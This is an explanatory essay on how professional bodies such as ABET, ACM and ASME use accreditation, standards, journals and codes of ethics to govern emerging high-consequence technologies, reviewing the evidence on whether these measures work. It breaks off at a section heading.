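# How professional bodies govern emerging high-consequence technologies

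## What are professional bodies, and what powers do they have?

A professional body is a membership organisation of experts that sets expectations for how people should train for a field and behave once they practise it. Lester (2016), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in Four UK Professional Communities*, puts the number of professional groups in the United Kingdom at about 400. For most of them, he writes, the state either has no interest in regulating the work or is content with the members' own arrangements. Medicine and law, which most people think of first, are therefore unusual. Lester has helped several small professions set up their own rules, and he found that they often modelled themselves on the big ones and so expected far more state support and influence than they were likely to get.

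People can easily make the same mistake with high-consequence technologies, meaning those whose misuse or failure could harm very many people or be hard to reverse. What a professional body can do about these technologies depends on its powers and on who backs those powers.

### Kinds of body

Professional bodies are easier to identify by who belongs to them and what they are for than by what they are called. In *Foundations of Professional Bodies*, Friedman found that of 513 professional bodies, 31% call themselves associations, 30% institutes and 16% societies, with colleges, institutions and councils at 5% each.

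| Kind of body | Who belongs to it | Main business | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned society | People who study a discipline | Meetings, journals, prizes | Royal Geographical Society |
| National academy | Researchers whom existing members elect | Honouring eminent scientists, advising government | US National Academy of Sciences |
| Professional association | Practitioners of an occupation | Representing them, writing a code of ethics | American Medical Association |
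| Chartered institute | Practitioners, some with a chartered title | Assessing candidates and awarding the title | Landscape Institute (UK) |
| Statutory licensing board | No members; practitioners must register with it | Deciding who may practise | General Medical Council (UK) |
| Standards body | Experts from firms, government and elsewhere, sitting on committees | Technical standards for products and processes | British Standards Institution |
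| Trade association | Companies | Speaking for an industry | Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry |
| Trade union | Employees | Bargaining over pay and conditions | Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (US) |

Many organisations fit more than one of these rows. The British Medical Association is both a professional association and a trade union. The Landscape Institute both serves and regulates its members, whereas English solicitors are represented by the Law Society and regulated by a separate Solicitors Regulation Authority. The Complementary and Natural Healthcare Council, a voluntary British register for complementary therapists, illustrates the case for splitting the two jobs when it explains its own role. It has registrants rather than members, and says it acts in the public interest, whereas practitioners set up associations to act in their own.

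Professionals care about the difference between a profession and a union, sometimes even when this works against their interests. The sociologist Larson (2018), in *Professions Today*, recalls that her work on the subject began with a puzzle about architects. They earned little and their employers could lay them off from one day to the next, yet they responded to an attempt to organise them by saying it was "unprofessional" to unionise.

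### The powers, from weakest to strongest

Advice is the weakest of these powers. Under its charter, the US National Academy of Sciences must investigate a scientific question when a government department asks, but the department does not have to follow the report. Convening people can achieve more. In 1964 an international conference of heritage conservators (the people who repair and preserve museum objects) drew up a basic code of practice, and Lester treats it as one of the events that turned conservation into a profession. The process was slow, though, and Britain had no mainstream scheme for recognising qualified conservators until 1999.

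A society that owns a journal can also refuse to publish a paper. The author may lose prestige, and perhaps a grant or a job. But the author can send the paper to another journal or post it online, so a refusal keeps the work out of circulation only if other editors also refuse it.

Professional bodies can reach people before they enter the field by accrediting courses. The Landscape Institute had approved 31 British university degrees when Lester wrote, and it considered graduates of other courses separately. "Accreditation" has a second meaning, which causes confusion in discussions of AI. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it means checking that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify. UKAS, the national accreditation service, does this in Britain.

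Next come the powers over individuals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* draws the basic line. A non-governmental body issues a certification, which conveys that someone has the knowledge or skill for a job. A government agency awards a licence, which conveys legal authority to do the job at all. On the Bureau's figures 21.6% of American workers held a licence in 2025 and another 2.5% held only a certification. The spread between occupations is enormous:

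| US occupational group, 2025 | Licence | Certification only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 71.3% | 3.8% | 24.9% |
| Legal | 59.8% | 2.4% | 37.8% |
| Life, physical and social science | 21.6% | 2.7% | 75.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19.1% | 3.3% | 77.6% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% | 6.9% | 86.7% |

Computing never became a licensed field, and it is the only group in this table where workers with a certification alone outnumber those with a licence.

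Registration doesn't fit neatly between the two because its meaning varies by country. In Britain, a professional register is a public list of people who meet a body's standard and can be removed for misconduct. American policy documents often use "registration" for something less strict. The National Conference of State Legislatures, for example, places it before voluntary certification on a continuum that starts with leaving things to the market. The British sense is more useful here because it includes the power to remove someone.

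How much removal harms a practitioner depends on what work they can still do afterwards. If the General Medical Council strikes off a doctor, that doctor cannot lawfully practise medicine in Britain. A conservator who loses accredited status can still work without it, as the large majority of UK conservators do. Lester reports that only a little over 800 of an estimated 3,500 practitioners in the UK held that status through the main professional body.

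The strongest power is barring people from work. The law may reserve a title, so that only qualified people may use it, or, more strongly, reserve a function, so that only they may carry out a certain task. "Architect" is a reserved title in Britain, but people who do not use the word may still design buildings. A royal charter, which many British institutes prize, gives less power than either. It lets an institute award a chartered title that nobody else can award, and the authorities can revoke the charter if the institute acts against the public interest. As Lester points out, a charter confers no privileges in the labour market.

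Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, one of the standard sociological accounts, argues that apart from soldiers, police and some criminals, "occupations have no real power of their own". They have knowledge and skill, and must persuade someone with power to back them. A professional body can advise, convene and publish with little more than money and a reputation, but it needs the state to legally bar people from working. Accreditation, certification and voluntary registers fall in between, and employers, clients or insurers can give them much of the force that a statute would. American hospitals commonly expect their doctors to hold a specialty board's certification, although the law requires only a licence. In British conservation, some of the pressure for a register came from client bodies, and it grew as many of them stopped employing conservators and began hiring contractors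 whose competence they had to judge from outside. Insurers can exert similar pressure by declining to cover people without a credential. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that favours less licensing, lists bonding and insurance among the alternatives to it.

### Why let experts police one another?

The usual justification for professional bodies is that clients cannot fully judge the quality of expert work. A patient can tell whether an operation hurt and whether they got better, but not whether it was well judged. Economists call this an information asymmetry. *A Normative Model of Professionalization* (Pouryousefi, 2013) bases its account of professions on this problem, describing them as institutions that create trust where a market would otherwise fail.

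The classic functionalist account, which explains professions by the job they do for society, comes from Parsons. In *The Professions and Social Structure*, Parsons (1939) observed that a doctor gives "orders" although the only penalty for disobeying them is possible damage to the patient's own health. The doctor's authority rests on technical competence and doesn't extend beyond the field. Parsons was wary of the idea that professionals are simply nicer people than businessmen, and suggested that perhaps much the same motives operate in both and the difference lies in the institutions around them. In *Professions*, an encyclopedia entry, Parsons (1968) argued that a full profession must, by definition, have some institutional means of making sure that its members put their competence to socially responsible uses.

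Freidson describes the argument professions make to governments for regulating themselves. They say their work is valuable, and dangerous in untrained hands. Lay people can neither do the work nor evaluate it, so their choices in a free market will not protect them. Only fellow experts can judge it, so the state should leave them to control entry and discipline. Since a monopoly invites abuse, the profession must also show that its members will resist the temptation, and it does this through ethics training, codes and disciplinary procedures. Freidson thought professions rarely, if ever, live up to these claims.

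The rival account is that professions seek the monopoly for their own benefit. In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Larson described a "professional project", an organised effort to turn scarce knowledge into secure income and status. Sociologists call the mechanism closure. Practitioners lengthen and standardise the training, which recruits will accept only if it leads to a protected market. Competition cannot provide that protection, so the profession asks the state to guarantee it. Larson has since criticised her own book for treating professions as united from the start, when that unity had to be built, and for generalising from England and the United States, since in Germany the state ran the examinations. She also cites historical work on medicine in which a strong state gave doctors privileges before they had shown any technical superiority over their rivals. That is hard to reconcile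 with the claim that the monopoly exists to protect patients.

Abbott's *The System of Professions* shifted attention from single professions to their contests over jurisdiction, the recognised right to handle a certain kind of problem. For example, some American laws allow only dentists to perform certain tasks and stop dental hygienists from opening independent offices. One can read such a rule as protecting patients or as protecting dentists, and its wording does not establish which reading is correct.

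Evidence on prices and quality should help in judging the two theories. The White House's *New Data Show Roughly One Quarter US Workers Hold Occupational License* (2016) accepted that licensing can protect consumers but warned that it can also raise the wages of licensed workers and create needless barriers for everyone else. The R Street Institute's *New White House report gives states a license to deregulate* goes further, citing studies in which licensing raised prices by between 3 and 16 percent and others that found no effect on quality in occupations from floristry to teaching. R Street campaigns for deregulation, and floristry is a weak test because customers can easily judge the quality for themselves. Teaching is a better one. The price findings fit the closure theory well, but they do not show that patients could safely choose among unlicensed surgeons. Both theories are probably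 true of most professions.

### Why emerging high-consequence technologies are a hard case

Both theories describe a practitioner serving a client. Freidson observed that professionals decide how to do the work when their clients are many, unorganised and individually weak, but that clients who are few, sophisticated and rich "call many of the shots". He cited research on Chicago lawyers, in which prestigious firms serving corporations had less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers had over theirs. Large employers have a similar effect. *Introduction*, Muzio and Kirkpatrick's (2011) overview of research on professions and organisations, reports that the biggest British law firms set up their own training in place of the broad programme the Law Society favoured, and that large accounting and law firms have become harder for their professional associations to influence. When only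 a few well-funded organisations can build a new technology, its experts have less power over the organisations they work for.

The people at risk may also not be clients. If an engineered pathogen escapes or a powerful AI system fails badly, the harm falls on strangers who never hired anyone and cannot switch to another provider. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new hazards, describes a general pattern in which the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. A disciplinary system that relies on client complaints will miss most of these harms, because the client may be satisfied.

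To discipline someone for poor work, a professional body also needs an agreed standard of good practice. A tribunal can find a surgeon incompetent because surgeons broadly agree on how to do the operation. In a young field, the few people able to judge the work may still disagree about good practice, and many of them will be colleagues or competitors of the person under scrutiny. The UK government faced this lack of agreement when it considered certifying the methods that firms use to check AI systems. It concluded that best practice was still emerging and that certification might imply a consensus that did not exist.

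Waiting for practice to settle can make a technology harder to control, a problem best known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change or to justify the restriction. By the time the harms are plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge puts it (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Law is especially exposed to this problem because legislators usually want evidence of harm before they act.

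The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that societies have coped fairly well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, and when a small number of competent operators can build precaution into their equipment and routines, as in civil aviation and nuclear power. It also treats as more manageable the risks that arise from scientific research itself, before anyone deploys the results. The hard cases are new causal mechanisms of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI looks like a candidate for all three. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power.

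According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, designing systems that tolerate error, and making experts less dogmatic. A professional body could plausibly reduce that dogmatism or increase it.

The dilemma affects which powers on the scale a professional body can use, and when. Barring people from work requires a statute and a reasonably settled test of competence, and both tend to come late. In the early years, when changing course would be easy, a body will usually have only advice, meetings and its journals, and anyone determined to go ahead can ignore all of them. Its one advantage at that stage is that there are still few people to persuade.

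## How do they shape training, norms and conduct?

Professional bodies have the most influence over people who have not yet joined the field. A student who wants a recognised degree has to take the course as the department teaches it, whereas an established engineer can ignore a society's seminar, and the head of a large firm may sit on the committee that planned it. These bodies' methods differ mainly in how senior the people they can influence are and how many years they take to work.

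### Training

In the United States, ABET, a federation of professional and technical societies (28 in 2006), accredits engineering degrees. A university department writes a report on its own programme, volunteers from the relevant society visit to check it, and a commission votes on whether to accredit the programme for up to six years. Prados and Peterson, in *Quality Assurance of Engineering Education*, describe the decision as a professional judgment about whether a programme meets set standards. Departments can decline to take part, but many state boards want applicants for an engineering licence to have an accredited degree, so a department that lost accreditation would probably lose students.

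For most of the second half of the twentieth century, ABET's standards specified what programmes had to teach and the staff and facilities they needed. In 1996 its board adopted Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000), which judged programmes by what students learn rather than what departments teach. Programmes now had to show that their graduates met 11 outcomes. Some were technical, such as applying mathematics or conducting experiments. Others covered teamwork, communication, professional and ethical responsibility, and the effects of engineering on society. According to Peterson (2024), *A longitudial study of the ABET outcomes based accreditation model*, the criteria were first used in 1998 and became compulsory in 2001.

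ABET then commissioned researchers at Pennsylvania State University to find out whether the reform had worked. In *Engineering Change*, Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein (2006) surveyed 5,494 people who graduated in 1994, before the reform, and 4,330 who graduated in 2004, after it, as well as 1,243 faculty members, 147 programme heads and 1,622 employers. The graduates rated their own ability at the time they left university, on a five-point scale, and the researchers adjusted for differences in students' backgrounds and institutions. Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes*, describe the sample of 203 programmes at 40 institutions as nationally representative.

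The class of 2004 rated itself higher on all nine scales, by 0.07 to 0.80 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), with an average gap of 0.36. Employers gave a more mixed account.

| Ability | Graduates' self-ratings, 2004 against 1994 (standard deviations) | Change employers saw over 7 to 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of societal and global issues | +0.80 | Slight decline in understanding the context of their work |
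| Applying engineering skills | +0.47 | None |
| Group skills | +0.47 | Modest improvement |
| Ethics and professionalism | +0.46 | Not rated separately |
| Applying mathematics and science | +0.07 | None |

On ethics, a gap of 0.46 would put the average 2004 graduate at about the 68th percentile of the class of 1994. That is a large change for accreditation rules to produce, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. The researchers collected all their data in 2003–04, so the 1994 graduates were rating their earlier abilities from memory, after a decade of work that may have taught them how little they knew when they started. Self-ratings do track test scores fairly well when averaged over groups, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.70, but those tests measure academic knowledge, and a good score does not show that someone would refuse to approve an unsafe design. The researchers had also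 planned to compare scores on the Fundamentals of Engineering examination but could not get permission to use them. Another reason for doubt is that graduates reported their biggest gain in roughly the area where employers saw a decline.

There is stronger evidence that accreditation changed teaching. At least three-quarters of programme heads reported more emphasis on communication, teamwork and design, and half to two-thirds of faculty said they made more use of methods such as group work and case studies. About 70% of programme heads gave ABET moderate or strong credit for the changes, compared with 28% of faculty, while 82% of faculty credited themselves. When Lattuca and colleagues controlled for other influences, they still found that ABET had an effect on every course-level change they measured. However, all accredited departments had to adopt the criteria, so none could serve as a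 comparison group.

Students who were active in a campus chapter of a professional society rated themselves higher on at least six of the nine scales, though the effect was weaker than that of good classroom teaching. Keen students are presumably more likely to join, which could explain some of the difference.

Accreditation works slowly, and it affects new entrants first and the academics who teach them second. The class of 2004 graduated eight years after the board's vote. The next major revision also took eight years, according to NSPE's *Revised ABET Criteria Will Prepare Students for the Future of Engineering* (2018), and applied only from 2019–20. Graduates then need perhaps 10 or 20 years to reach positions where they direct others' work, so the 1996 reform would have begun to affect senior engineers through its graduates some time after 2010.

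Computing has a looser arrangement. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society for computer scientists, published a model curriculum in 1968 and has revised it roughly every decade since, later with the IEEE Computer Society. The latest version, CS2023, is the first that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) helped to write, according to ACM's *Introduction to CS2023* (2024).

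ACM's *Principles and Processes* (2024) describes how the revision was run. The 17 steering committee members were volunteers who promised at least ten hours a month. Each took charge of one subject, or "knowledge area", and recruited experts to revise it, which brought the task force to 94 members from 17 countries. The committee surveyed 427 educators and 865 people in industry, published three drafts between May 2022 and August 2023, and finalised the report in January 2024. Some chapters had little outside review. The AI chapter received two reviews and the ethics chapter three across two formal rounds.

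The "CS Core", the material every computer science graduate should know, takes 270 teaching hours. AI gets 12 of them, or 4.4%, according to *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026). The hours table in *Body of Knowledge* gives 18 to "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" and 55 to mathematics and statistics. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, a list of ethics topics that seems to date from the drafting stage, includes privacy, accountability and liability, professional codes, and how to recognise and report work that may break the law or a code of ethics. In the final curriculum, ACM (2025) also counts three of the 18 ethics hours towards teamwork in software engineering and another three towards working out what a product should do.

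The drafters wanted ethics taught throughout the degree. *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024) describes a plan to put an ethics unit in each of the other 16 subjects, and ACM claims in its *Executive Summary* (2024) that ethics is now an integral part of most of them.

No department has to follow CS2023, though. Barkhuff (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, used a sample of 100 programmes to estimate that 55% of American computer science degrees require any computing ethics. Barkhuff identifies accreditation and the university's research intensity as major drivers of the requirement. ABET, which accredits computing degrees as well as engineering ones, expects graduates to take legal and ethical principles into account in their work, according to criteria quoted in *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025).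 Departments that seek accreditation may already be more interested in ethics, but the difference is what one would expect if recommendations have less effect than conditions for accreditation.

Revising the curriculum every ten years is a serious weakness in a fast-moving field. ChatGPT appeared halfway through the drafting of CS2023, and the task force concluded that it was too early to predict how generative AI would affect computer science education, so it offered thought exercises instead. If the pattern holds, the next full revision will come in the early 2030s.

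### Norms

Shared training still has effects after graduation, because people who took similar courses end up running different organisations. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell attributed the growing similarity of organisations in the same field partly to pressure from governments and powerful customers, partly to imitation when managers are unsure what to do, and partly to the professions. They called the professions' influence normative isomorphism. People who studied the same material, belong to the same associations and move between the same employers tend to notice the same problems and think the same solutions reasonable. Employers reinforce this by hiring from a narrow pool and promoting people on similar criteria. Nobody has to enforce conformity, because unusual options are never considered.

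This works on mid-career staff and leaders as well as entrants, but it can spread bad practice as easily as good. It also makes professional bodies look like a force for keeping things as they are. Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002), in *Theorizing Change*, argue that they can help to change a field too, and divide such change into six stages:

1. A jolt, such as a new technology or law, unsettles established practice.
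2. New players arrive or existing ones gain ground, and the old consensus weakens.
3. Organisations try out their own solutions to local problems.
4. People turn the local experiments into a general argument. They name a failing that the whole field shares and explain why the new practice is the right answer to it. This is "theorisation".
5. The practice spreads as more organisations come to see its value.
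6. People take the practice for granted. Many ideas fade as fashions before they get this far.

Greenwood and colleagues studied chartered accountancy in Alberta, Canada, from 1977 to 1997. They read two decades of annual reports, committee papers, minutes and advertisements, and interviewed 25 people. At the start of the period, accounting firms mainly did audits, tax and insolvency work. By the end, several presented themselves as "multidisciplinary" practices that also sold management consulting and legal services. Accountants had to belong to the two bodies that governed the profession. The Alberta institute handled licensing, training and discipline, and the national institute dealt with standards of practice and strategy.

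The large accounting firms began the move into multidisciplinary work. The institutes argued for it, but their first attempt failed. In 1981 a committee of the Alberta institute called such work "practical and desirable" but didn't name any problem it would solve, and the committee's chairman later said that the report "sank without a trace". A national committee was more successful in 1986. It warned that information technology and changing views of the traditional audit threatened the whole profession, and it presented its remedy as modest. Every firm would keep a core of accounting, audit and tax, and could add other services if it wanted to.

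Smaller firms were mostly indifferent, but some accountants worried about standards. In a survey for the Alberta institute's 1989 plan, 53% of respondents were increasingly concerned that competition might be overriding professional considerations. The institutes framed broader services as a duty, arguing that clients were asking for broader advice and that accountants' objectivity made them the right people to give it. By 1993 a national task force was discussing how to make multidisciplinary firms work, and no longer whether they were a good idea. In 1996 another task force stressed the profession's values, such as objectivity and integrity, over its knowledge of accounts, which left no obvious limit on what an accountant might sell. By 1997 both institutes had endorsed the new definition, and they advertised accountants to the public as business advisers.

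The institutes' examinations and practice reviews stayed focused on accounting and audit. These mattered most to people in small firms, because large firms trained their own staff. The large firms were also well placed to steer the debate, as international firms held about 40% of the seats on the national institute's board and committees until the early 1990s. One managing partner told the researchers that "the Association has to follow". The large firms still found the institute's endorsement useful, partly because a request to government looks less self-serving when it comes from a whole profession.

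This is only one case, and it took almost 20 years even though opposition was mild and membership was compulsory. It also cannot show that the endorsement caused anyone to change, since the largest firms had already done so. Outsiders were harder to persuade. The chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission appears to have remained unconvinced, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the clients they audit. A professional body could use the same method to spread a safety practice that a few leading laboratories had adopted, or to give respectability to a practice that merely suited those laboratories.

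### Technical standards

A professional body can also write rules for products instead of practitioners. The best-known example is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code. A steam boiler holds water under pressure at well above its normal boiling point. If the shell breaks, much of that water turns to steam at once, with enough force to bring down a building. Explosions were common in nineteenth-century America. Congress passed a serious safety law for passenger steamboats in 1852, but regulating factory boilers was up to the states, and most did little about them.

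Insurers acted on boiler safety before engineers did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, required factory owners who wanted a policy to let an inspector in and address any problems he found. ASME, founded in 1880, published a code for testing boiler performance in 1884, but it had no code for building boilers safely for another three decades.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Another exploded at a shoe factory in nearby Lynn the following year. Massachusetts responded in 1907 with a law that set up a Board of Boiler Rules, whose construction rules were legally binding. Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers now had a commercial reason to want a single code, since a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. E. D. Meier, a boiler manufacturer who was ASME's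 president in 1911, appointed a committee to write one. After hearings with makers and users, ASME issued the first edition, dated 1914, in early 1915.

The code became legally binding only as individual states and cities wrote it into their laws and regulations, which manufacturers helped lobby for. In 1919 state and city inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which set common qualifications for inspectors and made it easier for one state to accept a boiler inspected in another. Before a manufacturer can put the ASME mark on a boiler, an authorised inspector, who often works for an insurance company, has to check it. Nearly every American state now enforces some part of the code.

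A standard of this kind applies to everyone who makes or runs the product, whatever their seniority and whether or not they belong to the society. A factory owner who has never heard of ASME still cannot legally install a boiler that fails inspection. Because the code applies so widely, people also have a reason to abuse it, and the Supreme Court later held ASME liable after volunteers used an interpretation of the code against a competitor.

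Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the code, because steel and welding improved over the same period and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines. ASME also had an easier task than a body writing a code for a new technology would have. Engineers had about a century of experience with steam by then. They knew broadly why boilers burst, and an inspector could measure the thickness of a plate or test a vessel under pressure. Even so, ASME took nearly ten years after the Brockton explosion to publish a code, and the states took many more to adopt it.

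### Journals, conferences and honours

Learned societies can act faster where they control something that researchers want. Frankel (1993), in *Professional Societies and Responsible Research Conduct*, calls publication "the hard currency of science" and notes that societies own many of the major journals. In one of his examples, the Society for Neuroscience chose not to write general ethical standards for its members' research and left universities to investigate misconduct. It set rules only for what it directly controlled, which was papers in its journal and abstracts for its annual meeting. Those rules rejected "honorary authorship", the practice of listing someone, often a senior colleague, who contributed little to the work. Frankel found authorship standards at nine societies, but only this one addressed the practice by name. He worked at the American Association for the Advancement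 of Science, itself a scientific society, and his survey deliberately covered societies that were taking some action.

Professional societies' rules can conflict. The American Psychological Association asked researchers to keep their data for at least five years after publication, the American Federation for Clinical Research asked them to keep it indefinitely, and the neuroscientists asked them to keep it for as long as anyone might reasonably need it. A researcher who disliked one society's rule could sometimes publish under another's.

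Medical editors avoided this problem by acting together. Drug companies had been able to run several trials of a drug and publish only the favourable ones. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which included the editors of journals owned by the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, announced that its members would publish new trials only if researchers had entered them in a public register before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in July 2005, with a short grace period for trials already under way. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide report that the number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those five months.

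That is far quicker than anything accreditation has achieved, and it affected senior investigators and large companies as well as students. It worked because the companies needed prestigious journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. An organisation that can profit from its research without publishing has much less to lose. Conferences have similar power over people who want to present their work, and some AI conferences have tried to use it. They can also change their rules every year, whereas a curriculum committee may meet once a decade.

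Prizes and fellowships are among the few rewards that established people still compete for. The IEEE, the engineering society that includes the IEEE Computer Society, keeps its fellowships scarce by limiting new fellows each year to 0.1% of its voting members. But selectors usually reward technical achievements, often many years later, so ambitious researchers can learn from their choices what the field admires and little about how to behave. Revoking an honour would be a more direct sanction, but societies have been slow to allow it. The US National Academy of Sciences could not expel a member for misconduct until its members changed the rules in 2019.

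## Do codes of ethics change what practitioners do?

Many professional bodies have a code of ethics, a written statement of how members should behave. A code applies to senior members as well as new ones, unlike a curriculum, and covers their everyday work, unlike a journal's rules. ACM adopted a code for computing in 1972. In 2018 it published the code's first update since 1992, saying the code was meant to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. Three researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether it did.

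### The ACM experiment

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios about ethical problems at work. The professionals were Americans with at least five years' experience, and most were over 40. The researchers drew most of the scenarios from problems that programmers had posted on an online forum. Because people don't need a code to make easy choices, the researchers preferred scenarios that had divided people in a pilot.

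Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as its lead developer. The researchers then split the participants at random into two groups. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the ACM code was the backbone. They also saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each vignette, participants in both groups chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

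One vignette resembled a real dispute in which an engineer at Waymo, a self-driving car company, took code home and soon left for a competitor, Uber. Participants could download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

| Group | Take the data home | Unsure | Stay late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the code | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Students who did not | 1 | 1 | 32 |
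| Professionals who saw the code | 5 | 3 | 41 |
| Professionals who did not | 6 | 3 | 47 |

Among the students, 93% of those who saw the code would have stayed late, compared with 94% of those who did not. Among the professionals, 84% of both groups would have.

So many people chose to stay late that the code had little room to improve their answers. Other vignettes split opinion more evenly. The widest gap was among professionals on a different question about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code picked the first option, compared with 50% of the control group. But students' answers to the same question differed by only two percentage points, in the opposite direction. Testing 11 vignettes on two sets of participants gave 22 comparisons, about one of which would pass the usual significance test by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They then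 found no significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had barely looked at the code didn't change the result.

The study's groups were small. By a rough calculation, on a vignette where answers were evenly split, the code would have had to move about a quarter of the professionals from one answer to the other for the test to detect the effect reliably. The study could easily have missed a shift of five or ten percentage points, which would be well worth having across a whole profession. Participants also had only two actions to choose from, and what they said they would do may differ from what they would actually do. Because the control group had also read about ethical standards, the experiment measured only what the code's text adds to a general appeal to behave well.

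In some ways, though, the experiment's conditions favored the code. Participants had seen it minutes earlier and had read that their employer built its culture on it. They faced no deadline or angry manager, and they would have lost nothing by following the code. A working developer may not have looked at it for years, if ever. Of the 51 professionals who had heard of ACM, 12 did not know it had a code. But the experiment left out what a professional body might add to the text, such as training, discussion and the threat of discipline, so it is weak evidence about a code that comes with those.

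Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) cites it in arguing that codes alone are insufficient, so developers need to deliberate about ethical questions as they build a product. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, cites research in which ethical frameworks often lacked guidance that people could act on. Teaching ethical theory may not fill this gap. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students choose jobs, describes research by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi in which few students taking a computing ethics course used the theories they had learned when they made decisions. It also cites a 2023 study in which engineers typically worried less about a technology's design than about how people would use it, which they had limited influence over.

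### The trouble with reminders

Some psychologists would have expected a brief look at a code to change behavior. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a paid test than students who had recalled books they had read. The idea was that most people want to think of themselves as honest, and a reminder of moral standards makes that harder to do while cheating. If so, a code on the office wall might have some effect even if nobody enforced it.

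In a replication that Verschuere and colleagues published in 2018, the reminder did not reduce cheating. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and more than 4,000 people. In a related 2012 paper, Shu and colleagues claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign the declaration of truth before they start instead of at the end. Working with others, they reported in 2020 that they could not reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after outside researchers showed that data in its field experiment, on car insurance customers, must have been fabricated.

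This rules out the simplest explanation of how a code could change behaviour. If codes do work, it is probably because of how organisations use them.

### Why the research on company codes disagrees

Most of the evidence comes from codes that companies write for their own staff. The largest review, Kaptein and Schwartz's *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, found 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant one, 14% had mixed results, and one study found that codes could do harm.

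These findings depend heavily on how researchers asked the question, so they should not be read as a narrow win for codes. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions of what went on at work, a method that tends to make codes look more effective than they are. In one such survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Studies of students tend to be more negative. Kaptein and Schwartz suggest this is because many of these studies measure the effect immediately after someone reads a code, which they think oversimplifies how codes influence people. The same criticism applies to the ACM experiment, although the professionals in it responded no better than the students.

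The studies also define "code" and "success" differently. Some researchers looked for less fraud, others for a better corporate reputation. Most checked only whether a company had a code, so a vague page of values counted the same as a detailed set of rules.

Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective records of what companies or their staff did. One examined 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980, and found a slight effect that was not statistically significant. Even that result is hard to interpret, because a company that expects legal trouble has an extra reason to write a code.

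Following the same organisation before and after it adopts a code would help show whether the code changes behaviour, but Kaptein and Schwartz knew of only three studies that followed organisations over time. In one, at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after a new code came in. Vehicle damage is a concrete measure and more convincing than managers' satisfaction, but Kaptein and Schwartz mention no comparison airport, and the damage could have fallen for other reasons. Kaptein also worked on that study, and as a consultant he had helped more than 40 companies develop codes.

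A company can dismiss someone who breaks its code, while most professional bodies can at worst remove a member. Somers compared the two kinds of code in *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001), a survey of 613 American management accountants. Accountants whose employers had a code perceived less wrongdoing at work, but professional codes had no such association. Accountants with either kind of code were no more likely to report unethical behaviour they had seen. The survey can't show that company codes reduced wrongdoing, because honest companies may be more likely to write them. Still, accountancy has well-established professional bodies, so accountants would be a good group in which to see an effect if professional codes made a difference on their own.

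Codes that people meet before they start work might do better. Many American colleges have an honour code, a set of rules against cheating that students usually pledge to follow. In *The Influence of Collegiate and Corporate Codes of Conduct on Ethics-Related Behavior* (1996), McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield surveyed 318 people in business who had graduated between 1962 and 1989 from two private liberal arts colleges, one with an honour code and one without. Those whose current employer had a code reported less unethical behaviour of their own, and the results suggested that the honour code could also have effects long after graduation. However, the evidence comes from only two colleges, which surely differed in other ways too, and graduates of the college with an honour code may be either more honest or more reluctant to admit dishonesty.

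### What scientific societies know about their own codes

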